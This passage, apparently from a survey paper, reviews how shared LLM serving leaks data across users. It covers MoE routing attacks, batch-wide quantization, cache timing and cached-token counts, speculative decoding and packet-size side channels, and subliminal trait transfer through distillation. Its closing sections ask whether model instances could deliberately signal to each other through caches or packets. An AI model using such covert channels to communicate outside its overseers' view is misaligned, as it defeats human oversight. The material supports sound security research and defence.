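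In most mixture-of-experts models, each token chooses its own experts. As *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains, the choice depends only on the token's own vector, so it does not connect one request with another. But too many tokens may choose the same expert, and some designs therefore limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

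$$B_e = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right),$$

where *n* is the number of experts, *k* the number each token uses, *B* the number of requests, *T* the number of tokens in each request, and *C* a factor that allows for some imbalance. With eight experts, two per token, eight requests of 12 tokens and *C* = 1.6, each expert accepts 38 of the 96 tokens. In the common version of this scheme, the server hands out places in the order of the batch. A token whose expert is already full skips that expert.

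Hayes and colleagues tested whether one user's requests could take the places that another user's tokens needed. They limited each expert in Mixtral-8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, to 38 tokens and put a request for the sum 1 + 1 last in a batch of eight. At first the model's most probable answer was 2, at 25.9 per cent. The researchers then varied the other seven requests at random and kept the changes that made this answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the seven requests filled one expert, a token from the sum lost its place there, and the most probable answer became 1.

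The attack worked when each expert was limited to 20 or 40 per cent of the batch's tokens, and failed when the limit was 50 per cent or more. It also failed when the sum came first in the batch. Mixtral's standard version has no such limit and is not vulnerable. The authors describe the test as a toy setting, and it concerns only interference with someone else's answer. To leak data, the victim's text would have to influence the attacker's output.

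Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this with a different design, expert-choice routing. Each expert processes the tokens in the batch that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, so tokens from different users compete for places. Two identical tokens with identical text before them get the same score. If they tie for an expert's last place, the software gives it to the one that comes first in the batch. The order of the batch therefore affects the output for an attacker's guess when the guess matches the victim's text, and the attacker can look for that effect.

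The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out one letter per token. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 words completely and 4,833 of the 4,838 letters. Each letter took an average of about 100 queries to the shared model, and many more to the attacker's own copy.

This success rate reflects conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. The model consisted of the first two layers of Mixtral, refitted with expert-choice routing. The attacker knew all its weights, controlled each request's position in the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside new guesses. Each guess was one of only 27 symbols, the lowercase letters and the space. The researchers also rounded the router's values to five digits to create ties, and relied on how one version of a software library breaks them on a GPU.

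The method also scales badly. To interpret the output, the attacker must consider which experts in each layer might have processed the token. With *D* layers of *N* experts, there are 2^(*DN*) combinations. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536, and each further layer of eight multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues consider the attack currently infeasible against real systems, although they list several ways it might become more efficient. They also expect almost any randomness, such as in the order of the batch, to disrupt it.

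Expert-choice routing is poorly suited to models that write one token at a time, because an expert would have to rank the current token against tokens that do not exist yet. One workaround is to rank the current tokens of different requests against each other. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) warns that this can make a model sensitive to which requests are in the batch and raises privacy concerns on shared services. Its method instead compares each token with a threshold fixed before the model runs, so tokens from different requests do not compete.

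Expert-choice routing suits diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once. In the models that *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes, none of the competing experts in the first layer with this routing selected 20 to 32 per cent of tokens, although a shared expert still processed every token. Such a model could leak information between users through this routing only if its experts ranked tokens from several requests together, so that the requests competed for the experts' capacity.

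### One scale for the whole batch

One way to store intermediate values in few digits is eight-bit dynamic quantization. The server finds the smallest and largest values as it runs, divides the range between them into 255 equal steps and rounds every value to the nearest step. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, write the size of a step as

$$\alpha = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{255}.$$

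If *X* holds the values of all the requests in a batch, one user's large value makes the steps coarser for everyone. Suppose the smallest value in the batch is 0 and one user's data contains the value 0.2:

| Largest value in the batch | Size of a step | 0.2 measured in steps | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 51 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.0392 | 5.1, rounded to 5 | 0.196 |
| 20 | 0.0784 | 2.55, rounded to 3 | 0.235 |

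The user's own data is the same in every row, and only the largest value differs. If that value belongs to someone else, the rounding error reveals something about that person's data.

Foerster and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could recover from such errors. They used three very small language models, with 1 million to 135 million parameters. Each batch contained one request from the attacker and one from the victim. At each step, the attacker saw only the log probability of the most likely token in the attacker's own output, and compared it with the values that various candidates for the victim's token would produce. The attack identified 99.6 to 100 per cent of the victim's tokens.

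These percentages cover only the runs that finished within four hours. On encyclopaedia text, 96 and 88 of 100 runs finished for the two general-purpose models, but only 12 finished for the smallest model, which was trained on children's stories. The attacker tries likely tokens first, so the search is slow when the model is bad at predicting the victim's text. The attacker tried an average of between 424 and 8,095 candidates per token, depending on the model and the text, compared with about 25,000 for a search in random order.

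In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the rounding errors let an attacker confirm a guess but gave almost no help with an image that the attacker did not have. When the victim's image was among the attacker's candidates, the attacker identified it in every trial on the two deeper networks. When it was not, the attacker named the right digit only 10 to 16 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The need for a matching candidate matters less for text, because the list of possible tokens is usually public.

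Giving each token its own scale prevents the leak. Foerster and colleagues report that this is more accurate and can be faster, and that most software for serving language models already does it in its eight-bit integer modes. In their survey, a single scale was still the default in one eight-bit mode of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, and in the general-purpose tools ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. The leak is therefore possible in current software, depending on the configuration.

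The researchers did not attack a running service, but they sent one prompt 20 times to a commercial service with the temperature at zero. The reported probabilities varied between replies. Such noise could hide the small differences that the attack needs.

### Proving that a model keeps users apart

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that searches a model for such mixing before deployment. It analyses the model's graph, a complete list of the model's operations and of which results feed into which.

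The checker numbers the users in a batch and labels all of each user's input with that user's number. It then follows the labels through the graph, using a rule for each type of operation. An operation on a single value keeps that value's label, while adding two values combines their labels. Taking the maximum over the whole batch combines every user's label. If the output for user 3 carries any label other than 3, the model fails.

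Storing every label for each value in a large model would take up too much space, so the checker stores only the smallest and largest. A value that depends on users 2, 3 and 5 gets the pair (2, 5), and one that depends only on user 3 gets (3, 3). The pair (2, 5) doesn't show that user 3 was involved, but two different numbers always mean that data from at least two users has mixed. Combining labels can only lower the smaller number or raise the larger one, so no later operation can hide the mixing.

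Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. It proved 361 of them free of leaks between users in a batch and found leaks in 269, caused by dynamic quantization that took its minimum and maximum over the whole batch. The authors say these accidental leaks may be difficult to exploit. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files. To reach one, it needs a valid file that uses batching, input sizes it can fix in advance, and a rule for every operation in the graph.

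A proof holds only for the input sizes that the checker examined. It does not cover response times, and it assumes that the server handles cached data correctly and returns each answer to the right user. Küchler and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a model's design before deployment can deliberately make it pass data between users.

The checker only determines which inputs can reach which outputs, which does not require knowing what the weights have learned. Schroeder de Witt's objection that nobody has a complete description of a trained model therefore does not apply here. But the checker's rules treat two ways of calculating the same sum as identical, so a model that passes can still return slightly different numbers in a large batch than in a small one.

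### Batch size and the order of addition

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the server should always pick the most probable token. A common explanation was that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post on its website, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to a different cause.

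A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time, but the batch size varies. The small programs that run on a GPU, called kernels, divide up their sums according to how much work there is. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results, which can change the rounding.

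Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, such a kernel always splits 1,000 cached entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

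Other measurements show that the effect is widespread and can change a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes batch size as the most common source of numerical noise. Its tests of OpenAI's service with the random numbers fixed found occasional differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, another popular open-source server, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny difference near the start of a long argument can change the rest of it.

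Training can make a model less sensitive but cannot solve the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that training a model to keep a wider gap between its top two choices cut the number of changed tokens by 35 per cent, with some loss of accuracy. It also found that some batch sizes and text lengths happen to produce no differences, so a tester who tried only texts of 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that a system was unaffected.

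At first, removing the effect slowed processing considerably. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) pointed out that on shared servers, a single request that requires repeatable results can force its whole batch to use the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56 per cent in one test.

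The latest methods add much less delay. On large models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels, many of which are already batch-invariant, and prevents the server from switching between them when the batch changes. *BlockLock* (2026) instead holds the shape of the batch constant, and reports a latency increase of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent.

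At least one major developer has built batch invariance into its software from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with "minimal performance overhead". The model uses two attention kernels, one for full loads and one for small remainders, which add numbers in the same order. Like most work on the subject, this is meant to make training reproducible and debugging easier, but it also removes the influence that users' requests have on each other through the batch.

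### From an influence to a channel

Thinking Machines Lab holds that no information leaks across the batch when answers vary in this way, because a user's answer depends on the size of the batch and not on what the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) makes this distinction precise. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output in any batch, and position-invariant if it gets the same output anywhere in a batch of fixed shape. A server with position-invariant kernels can keep other requests from affecting an answer by always using the same batch shape.

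Other users help determine the size of a batch, so batch-dependent arithmetic violates noninterference. By Kemmerer's conditions, anyone could communicate this way only if a sender could force a change and a receiver could recognise it. A change in the last digits of a result alters the text only where two tokens have nearly equal scores, and everyone else on the server also affects the batch size, like the bystander who flips the switch in Millen's example. The studies of batch size measured how often answers change, but did not test whether a sender could choose the change.

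Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Across three small models, 0.51 per cent of the safety results appeared to change with the batch when scored automatically. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspected cases and judged only 17 to be real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16 per cent. On a rerun of 55 suspected cases, the standard software reproduced 22 of the changes and batch-invariant kernels produced none, which is good evidence that the arithmetic was the cause, at least in those cases.

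Another of Kadadekar's tests varied which requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only detect differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar confirmed that the requests had run together in only 22.1 per cent of cases. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a small one.

The evidence is stronger for expert-choice routing and shared scales, because in both cases the attacker recovered text from another request without having been given it. However, the researchers arranged the batches themselves, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of only two requests. On a busy service, other users' tokens would also compete for places, and other users' values would also help set the scale. Both teams reported accuracy and the number of guesses, which are not enough to calculate the channel's capacity. Both studied side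 channels, and neither measured how much more a cooperating sender could convey.

### What expert selections reveal about text

All these attackers had to rely on faint traces in their own outputs. An attacker who can see which experts processed the victim's tokens has a much easier task. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to reconstruct text from these selections without seeing the model's words, scores or internal vectors.

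They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that sends each token to four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the selections for one token can carry at most

$$24 \times \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 363 \text{ bits}.$$

The model uses some combinations more often than others, and the frequencies that Nuriyev and Kulp measured lower this limit to 206 bits. They warn against reading either number as the amount of information about the token, because selections in different layers overlap heavily and also reflect the surrounding text. Still, identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes fewer than 18 bits, far below either limit.

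Nuriyev and Kulp trained two kinds of decoder on examples that paired text with the selections. The simpler kind considered each token separately and identified 63.1 per cent of tokens correctly. The better kind processed 32 tokens together, so it could use context. After training on 100 million tokens, it correctly identified 91.2 per cent of tokens in new text. Replacing some of the selections at random reduced its accuracy, but it could still recover some of the text.

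These results assume that the attacker sees the selections in all 24 layers and can collect training examples from the same kind of model. The researchers did not test whether the attack transfers to other models or how accurate it is with only some of the layers, and they have no systematic results for texts much longer than 32 tokens.

An ordinary user of a hosted model does not see expert selections. The operator can record them, and if a model runs on several companies' machines, each company can observe the experts on its own machines. Another program on the same machine may also infer them. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoEcho*, using traces that the experts leave in shared hardware. They report a success rate of 99.8 per cent in inferring patients' private inputs from health records and 92.8 per cent in reconstructing a model's responses. They had to run a program on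 the victim's machine and, for the attacks on GPUs, needed access to the chip's performance counters.

While a model reads a prompt, such an attacker learns only how many tokens each expert handled, but these totals still depend on the prompt's subject. Ding and colleagues recorded them directly for prompts about different illnesses in a model with 1,664 experts across all its layers. The loads of 353 experts differed clearly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, the number was 85.

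*GATEBLEED* (2025) used a different hardware effect and reports 100 per cent accuracy in identifying which expert had run. Its model was a much easier target because the researchers built it with only two experts per choice and made one considerably deeper than the other.

Changing the routing rule would remove the competition between users, but expert selections would still reveal text, because a mixture of experts chooses experts to suit each token. This exposure therefore affects far more current models than expert-choice routing does. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to protect records of expert selections as carefully as the text itself. If an operator deletes users' prompts but keeps these records, someone with a suitable decoder might still recover much of what the users wrote.

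## Measurements of running services: response time, caches and traffic

Users of a hosted model can measure how quickly its answers arrive, and anyone on the network between them and the service can see the size and timing of each encrypted packet. Researchers have tested commercial services and open-source software to find out how much these observations reveal.

### Shared prompt caches

A cache speeds up the start of a reply only if the prompt's opening exactly matches stored text from the first token. When customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply to a long prompt suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening. Caching is now standard. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), OpenAI applies it automatically to long prompts, Anthropic lets developers mark what to store, and Google offers both.

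Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each provider they collected 250 response times for prompts that might be in the cache and 250 for random prompts that could not be. They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

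$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\mathrm{hit}}(t) - F_{\mathrm{miss}}(t)\right],$$

where *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that have started by time *t*. If 70 per cent of the possibly cached prompts get a reply within 0.4 seconds and only 20 per cent of the new ones do, the gap is at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues counted caching as detected only if chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of a little under 0.3 is enough.

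They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of these, unrelated users shared a cache. At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, this was true of an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, but not of the chat models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

Detecting that a service has a cache is easier than classifying a single reply as cached or uncached. The researchers measured how well single replies could be classified using average precision, the share of replies labelled as cached that came from the cached set, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Guessing would score about 0.5, and most services scored around 0.8. On short prompts, the score fell to chance. DeepSeek's service reported cached tokens in its replies, but there was no detectable difference in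 its response times, so a cache does not always produce a usable timing signal.

Gu and colleagues could not extract other users' prompts word by word because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They also could not simply repeat a measurement, because each test prompt enters the cache and may itself make the next reply fast. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

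Cache sharing between accounts later reappeared through gateways. A gateway such as OpenRouter forwards many customers' requests to model providers under its own account, so the provider treats them as one customer and lets all their requests share a cache. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None showed sharing between accounts when Fahey queried them directly, but all three did through OpenRouter's default mode, to very different degrees. At Groq, every reply that reported a cached-token count showed a match with another account's text. At Fireworks, the evidence was a clear difference in timing. At OpenAI, only 4.8 per cent of requests showed a match, far below Fahey's detection threshold of 50 per cent. Even so, a match on random text is hard to explain without some sharing. The sharing disappeared when customers used their own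 provider accounts through OpenRouter.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same problem still widespread in August 2026. None of the five open-source gateways they examined gave each customer a separate provider account by default. On every gateway, with both OpenAI and Anthropic as the provider, a customer could detect text sent by another customer who shared the same account. Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, they found sharing between accounts for 12 and no sharing on the path they tested for one. Tests of another 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. The 12 models accounted for 33.7 per cent of the text processed by all 28, but this is not the share of requests at risk, because each result came from a single pair of accounts.

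Sun and colleagues used reported counts of cached tokens instead of response times. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so they often state in each reply how many there were. When read through these counts, the cache is a storage channel, and the receiver does not need to measure time.

This exact number also made it possible to recover a short message. On one commercial route, a controlled account stored eight words, each drawn from a list of four (4⁸ = 65,536 possible messages, or 16 bits), and a second account recovered all eight. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run in which the first account sent nothing. The conditions were favourable because the receiver knew the four options and the text before them. The researchers found no commercial route on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. They estimated that recovering eight words, each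 drawn from a list of 2,048, would take 98,370 requests.

Giving every customer a separate provider account is difficult for a large gateway. Anthropic, for instance, allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more customers must put some of them in the same workspace. The alternative is to attach a customer's secret label to each cache entry, so that nobody else's prompt can match it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) attributes three earlier attacks, which reconstructed prompts on open-source servers, to the lack of such a label. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang now support one, but Sun and colleagues found no commercial provider that offered it to customers as a guaranteed boundary.

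Labels cost money because they also prevent harmless reuse. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, separating all text by customer raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original. Sharing only public openings, such as a coding tool's standard instructions, and separating everything after them added 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces predictable text faster, and small differences in predictability add up, because a drafted token counts only if the main model accepts all those before it. If it accepts each token with probability α, the expected number accepted from a draft of three is

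$$E[L] = \alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3.$$

*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 56.5 per cent for chat and 51.8 per cent for mathematics when a small model drafts for a larger one. By the formula, these rates give 1.06 accepted tokens per draft for chat and 0.93 for mathematics. But acceptance varied far more within each subject than between subjects, so average speed alone is a poor guide to a conversation's topic, and the sequence of fast and slow moments contains more information.

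Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested whether commercial services answered easy requests faster than hard ones. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long over both. Preview versions from the following winter were about 10 per cent faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests. The speed of the later versions therefore depended on the content, though the researchers could not tell which technique OpenAI was using.

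The researchers then trained classifiers to infer a user's request from encrypted traffic. When the user sent one of two known requests, the classifier identified the right one 94.7 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60 per cent at first, because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. It rose to 100 per cent after the researchers used packet sizes to correct for this.

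Accuracy was lower in more realistic tests. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used both timing and sizes distinguished medical questions from programming questions with 79 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o. When the task was to identify which of ten languages was used, accuracy was 49 per cent for GPT-4 and 48 per cent for GPT-4o, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After about a month, a classifier for GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, while the classifiers for Claude still worked.

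Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead of timing, since a packet that contains more accepted tokens is larger. In open-source systems, they tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked, where guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

| Drafting method | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
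|---|---|---|
| REST, which looks up likely continuations in stored text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD, which uses a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE, which reuses sequences from earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, which predicts from the main model's internal vectors | 77.6% | 24% |

Accuracy falls at higher temperatures for most methods because the model's answers vary more from one run to the next. Accuracy also depends on knowing the exact questions. When users asked the same things in different words, it fell to at most 40 per cent for REST and about 20 per cent for BiLD and LADE.

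The EAGLE test used a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On the same connection, a classifier based on packet timing reached only 14.4 per cent, which fell to 6.4 per cent when the researchers simulated a busy server. Packet sizes are a more dependable signal than packet timing because network delays don't change them.

REST also leaks the contents of its store of earlier text to its own users. Tokens that arrive together must have come from the store, so a user who sees the grouping can tell which text was stored. Wei and colleagues recovered more than 25 tokens per second from a store of 120,000 conversations. They advise operators to fill such stores only with public text.

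Services can completely stop the leak through speed and packet size, but doing so adds traffic or delay. When Wei and colleagues padded every packet to the same size, an attacker could do no better than guess the question, but the amount of data sent for the tokens increased 230-fold. Random padding of up to 48 bytes required five to nine times the original data. It brought identification close to guessing for LADE and BiLD but left it at about 30 per cent for REST. To hide timing, Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate, with empty messages when no token is ready. At one token every 80 milliseconds, they calculate that this would add less than 10 per cent to the traffic and 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token. They informed OpenAI and Anthropic of their results in 2024 but report no change by either company.

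Switching off speculative decoding would still leave a simpler signal, because longer answers take longer to produce. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes how response time alone can expose the total number of tokens, which can reveal private information. This signal exists because the model generates text one token at a time, so a provider cannot remove it by disabling an optimisation.

### Sizes and timing of encrypted packets

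Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. In the common web protocol TLS, the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, so "elephant" produces a packet five bytes larger than "cat". An observer can therefore see the sequence of token lengths without being able to read the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises an attack by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed 27 per cent of responses from such sequences and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

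In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), who work at Microsoft, asked whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They tested 28 models from major providers. For each model, they sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the traffic. They trained classifiers on most of the versions and tested them on the rest.

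The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier would score 100 per cent and guessing about 50. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78. The Gemini services sent many tokens in each packet, which hides the lengths of individual words, but this cannot explain the result for Nova Pro, which sent about one token at a time.

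In practice, an eavesdropper would have to find a few target conversations among a great many others. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target in 10,000 conversations and estimated that, for 17 models, the classifier could find a fifth of the targets without a false alarm. The test data are too small to support such a precise estimate. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could still be two or three in 10,000, and fewer than one alarm in ten would then be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection cautiously, and they studied only one topic. However, they found that more training data improved the classifier, and an eavesdropper could also combine several conversations by the same person.

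The researchers notified all 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not answer. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of extra text to each message. All the main results predate these fixes.

McDonald and Bar Or tested the padding on GPT-4o mini as hosted by Microsoft, where it reduced the score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. A similar classifier that used timing alone had scored about 77 per cent on this model, so the padded sizes probably still helped the classifier. They still judged the remaining leak unlikely to be a practical risk with current techniques. In simulations with GPT-4o mini, grouping tokens in fives reduced the score by about 3.5 percentage points and inserting fake packets reduced it by about 4.8. Grouping worked much better for most other models. Fake packets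 typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

The underlying effect was still present in software tested in 2026. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of the ten models had answered. To identify the type of request, such as a summary or a programming task, the researchers used only the model's replies, because the length of the prompt would have made the task too easy. The classifier chose the right one of six types 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

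They also recorded groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, working together on ten kinds of task. The classifier identified the task about 85 per cent of the time. With traffic from only one agent, it was right between 66 and 78 per cent of the time, depending on how the group was organised. But a classifier trained on groups with one structure was right only 52 per cent of the time on groups with another.

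The leak occurs whenever a service sends text as the model produces it and does nothing to disguise the packets. These results show that it does not depend on a mistake by a particular provider. They do not show how well the commercial fixes of 2025 work, because the models ran on the researchers' own server.

### Whether a sender could use these signals

In nearly all these experiments, the sender leaked information by accident. The experiments show that a receiver can detect a change, but under Kemmerer's requirements, a covert channel also needs a sender that can produce the change deliberately and a receiver that knows what it means.

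The cache comes closest to meeting these requirements. Any customer can change its contents by sending a prompt, and in the 16-bit experiment a second account read what the first had stored. But the researchers operated both accounts with ordinary software. For two language models to do the same, the first would have to send its own requests, and the second would need access to response times or cached-token counts. The program that calls the model receives this data and need not pass it on to the model. The researchers did not test whether a model would discover such a signal or whether two models could agree on its meaning.

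A model has some control over packet sizes because it chooses its words, and longer words make larger packets. It also influences speculative decoding if it can write text that is easier or harder for the draft model to predict. None of these studies asked a model to do either deliberately. The receiver would also need to observe the network. Packet sizes would matter mainly to a receiver who can see the encrypted traffic but not its content, since a second model that receives the text can read the words themselves.

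The accuracy figures also do not show how much a deliberate sender could transmit. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that one group of traffic measurements reveals 3.02 bits about which of the ten models is running, out of a possible log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. But the operator chooses which model runs, and a model cannot change that between replies, so it could not use those three bits to send a message. A cooperating sender might find other patterns that are easier to recognise than anything in normal traffic, but these studies did not measure that.

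The providers' fixes would also work differently against a deliberate sender. Random padding adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still send information through noise at a lower rate. Sending packets of constant size at a constant rate would remove the signal from individual packets, although the total length of an answer could still vary. Separating caches by organisation protects one company from another, but model instances that a company runs under one account still share a cache.

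## Experiments on signals carried by weights and training data

The signals described in the last two sections disappear once the server finishes a request or clears its cache. Training has a lasting effect because it changes the weights, which every later user of the model shares. Companies increasingly use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that distillation can pass traits from one model to the other even when the output contains no reference to them. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

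### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue short lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and fine-tune it (train it further) on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. Under some training conditions, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning, although its new training data contained only numbers.

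Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that, in the original study, students named owls over 60 per cent of the time when the teacher's favourite animal was the owl, against a baseline of about 12 per cent. Lists of numbers, computer code and simple mathematical working could all carry traits.

Any extra training might change a model's answers, so these experiments need a control. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday requests, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted letters correctly 44.1 per cent of the time, up from 27.3 per cent. A closely matched control student, trained with the same settings on the same requests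 but with the original model's answers, scored 26.6 per cent, so the improvement came from the teacher's training in letter counting.

Transfer usually fails when teacher and student come from different base models. In the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another developer, on the letter-counting answers of a Qwen teacher. Nemotron then scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control and 9.8 per cent before training. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent. If the answers had contained an ordinary hint about counting letters, Nemotron should have benefited too.

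### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this failure. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the idea. Suppose the strength of a trait is *a*, the model's answer to an unrelated question is *a* + *b*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to have the trait raises *a* to 1, which also changes its answer to the unrelated question from 0 to 1.

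The student also starts at 0 and is trained only to give the unrelated answer 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. It therefore raises *a* and *b* equally until both are 0.5, and the student has acquired half of the trait. In a different model, the trait might depend on a third weight, *c*, which the same training would leave unchanged.

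Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give the algebra for larger networks. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that states how much each unrelated output changes when each weight changes. If the changes are small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One step of gradient descent with step size η, using squared error, then moves the student's weights by

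$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's first step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's change, unless that change has no effect on the unrelated outputs. Even then, the step does not point away from the teacher's change. If the teacher also took just one small step, moving in the teacher's direction makes the student better at whatever the teacher was learning.

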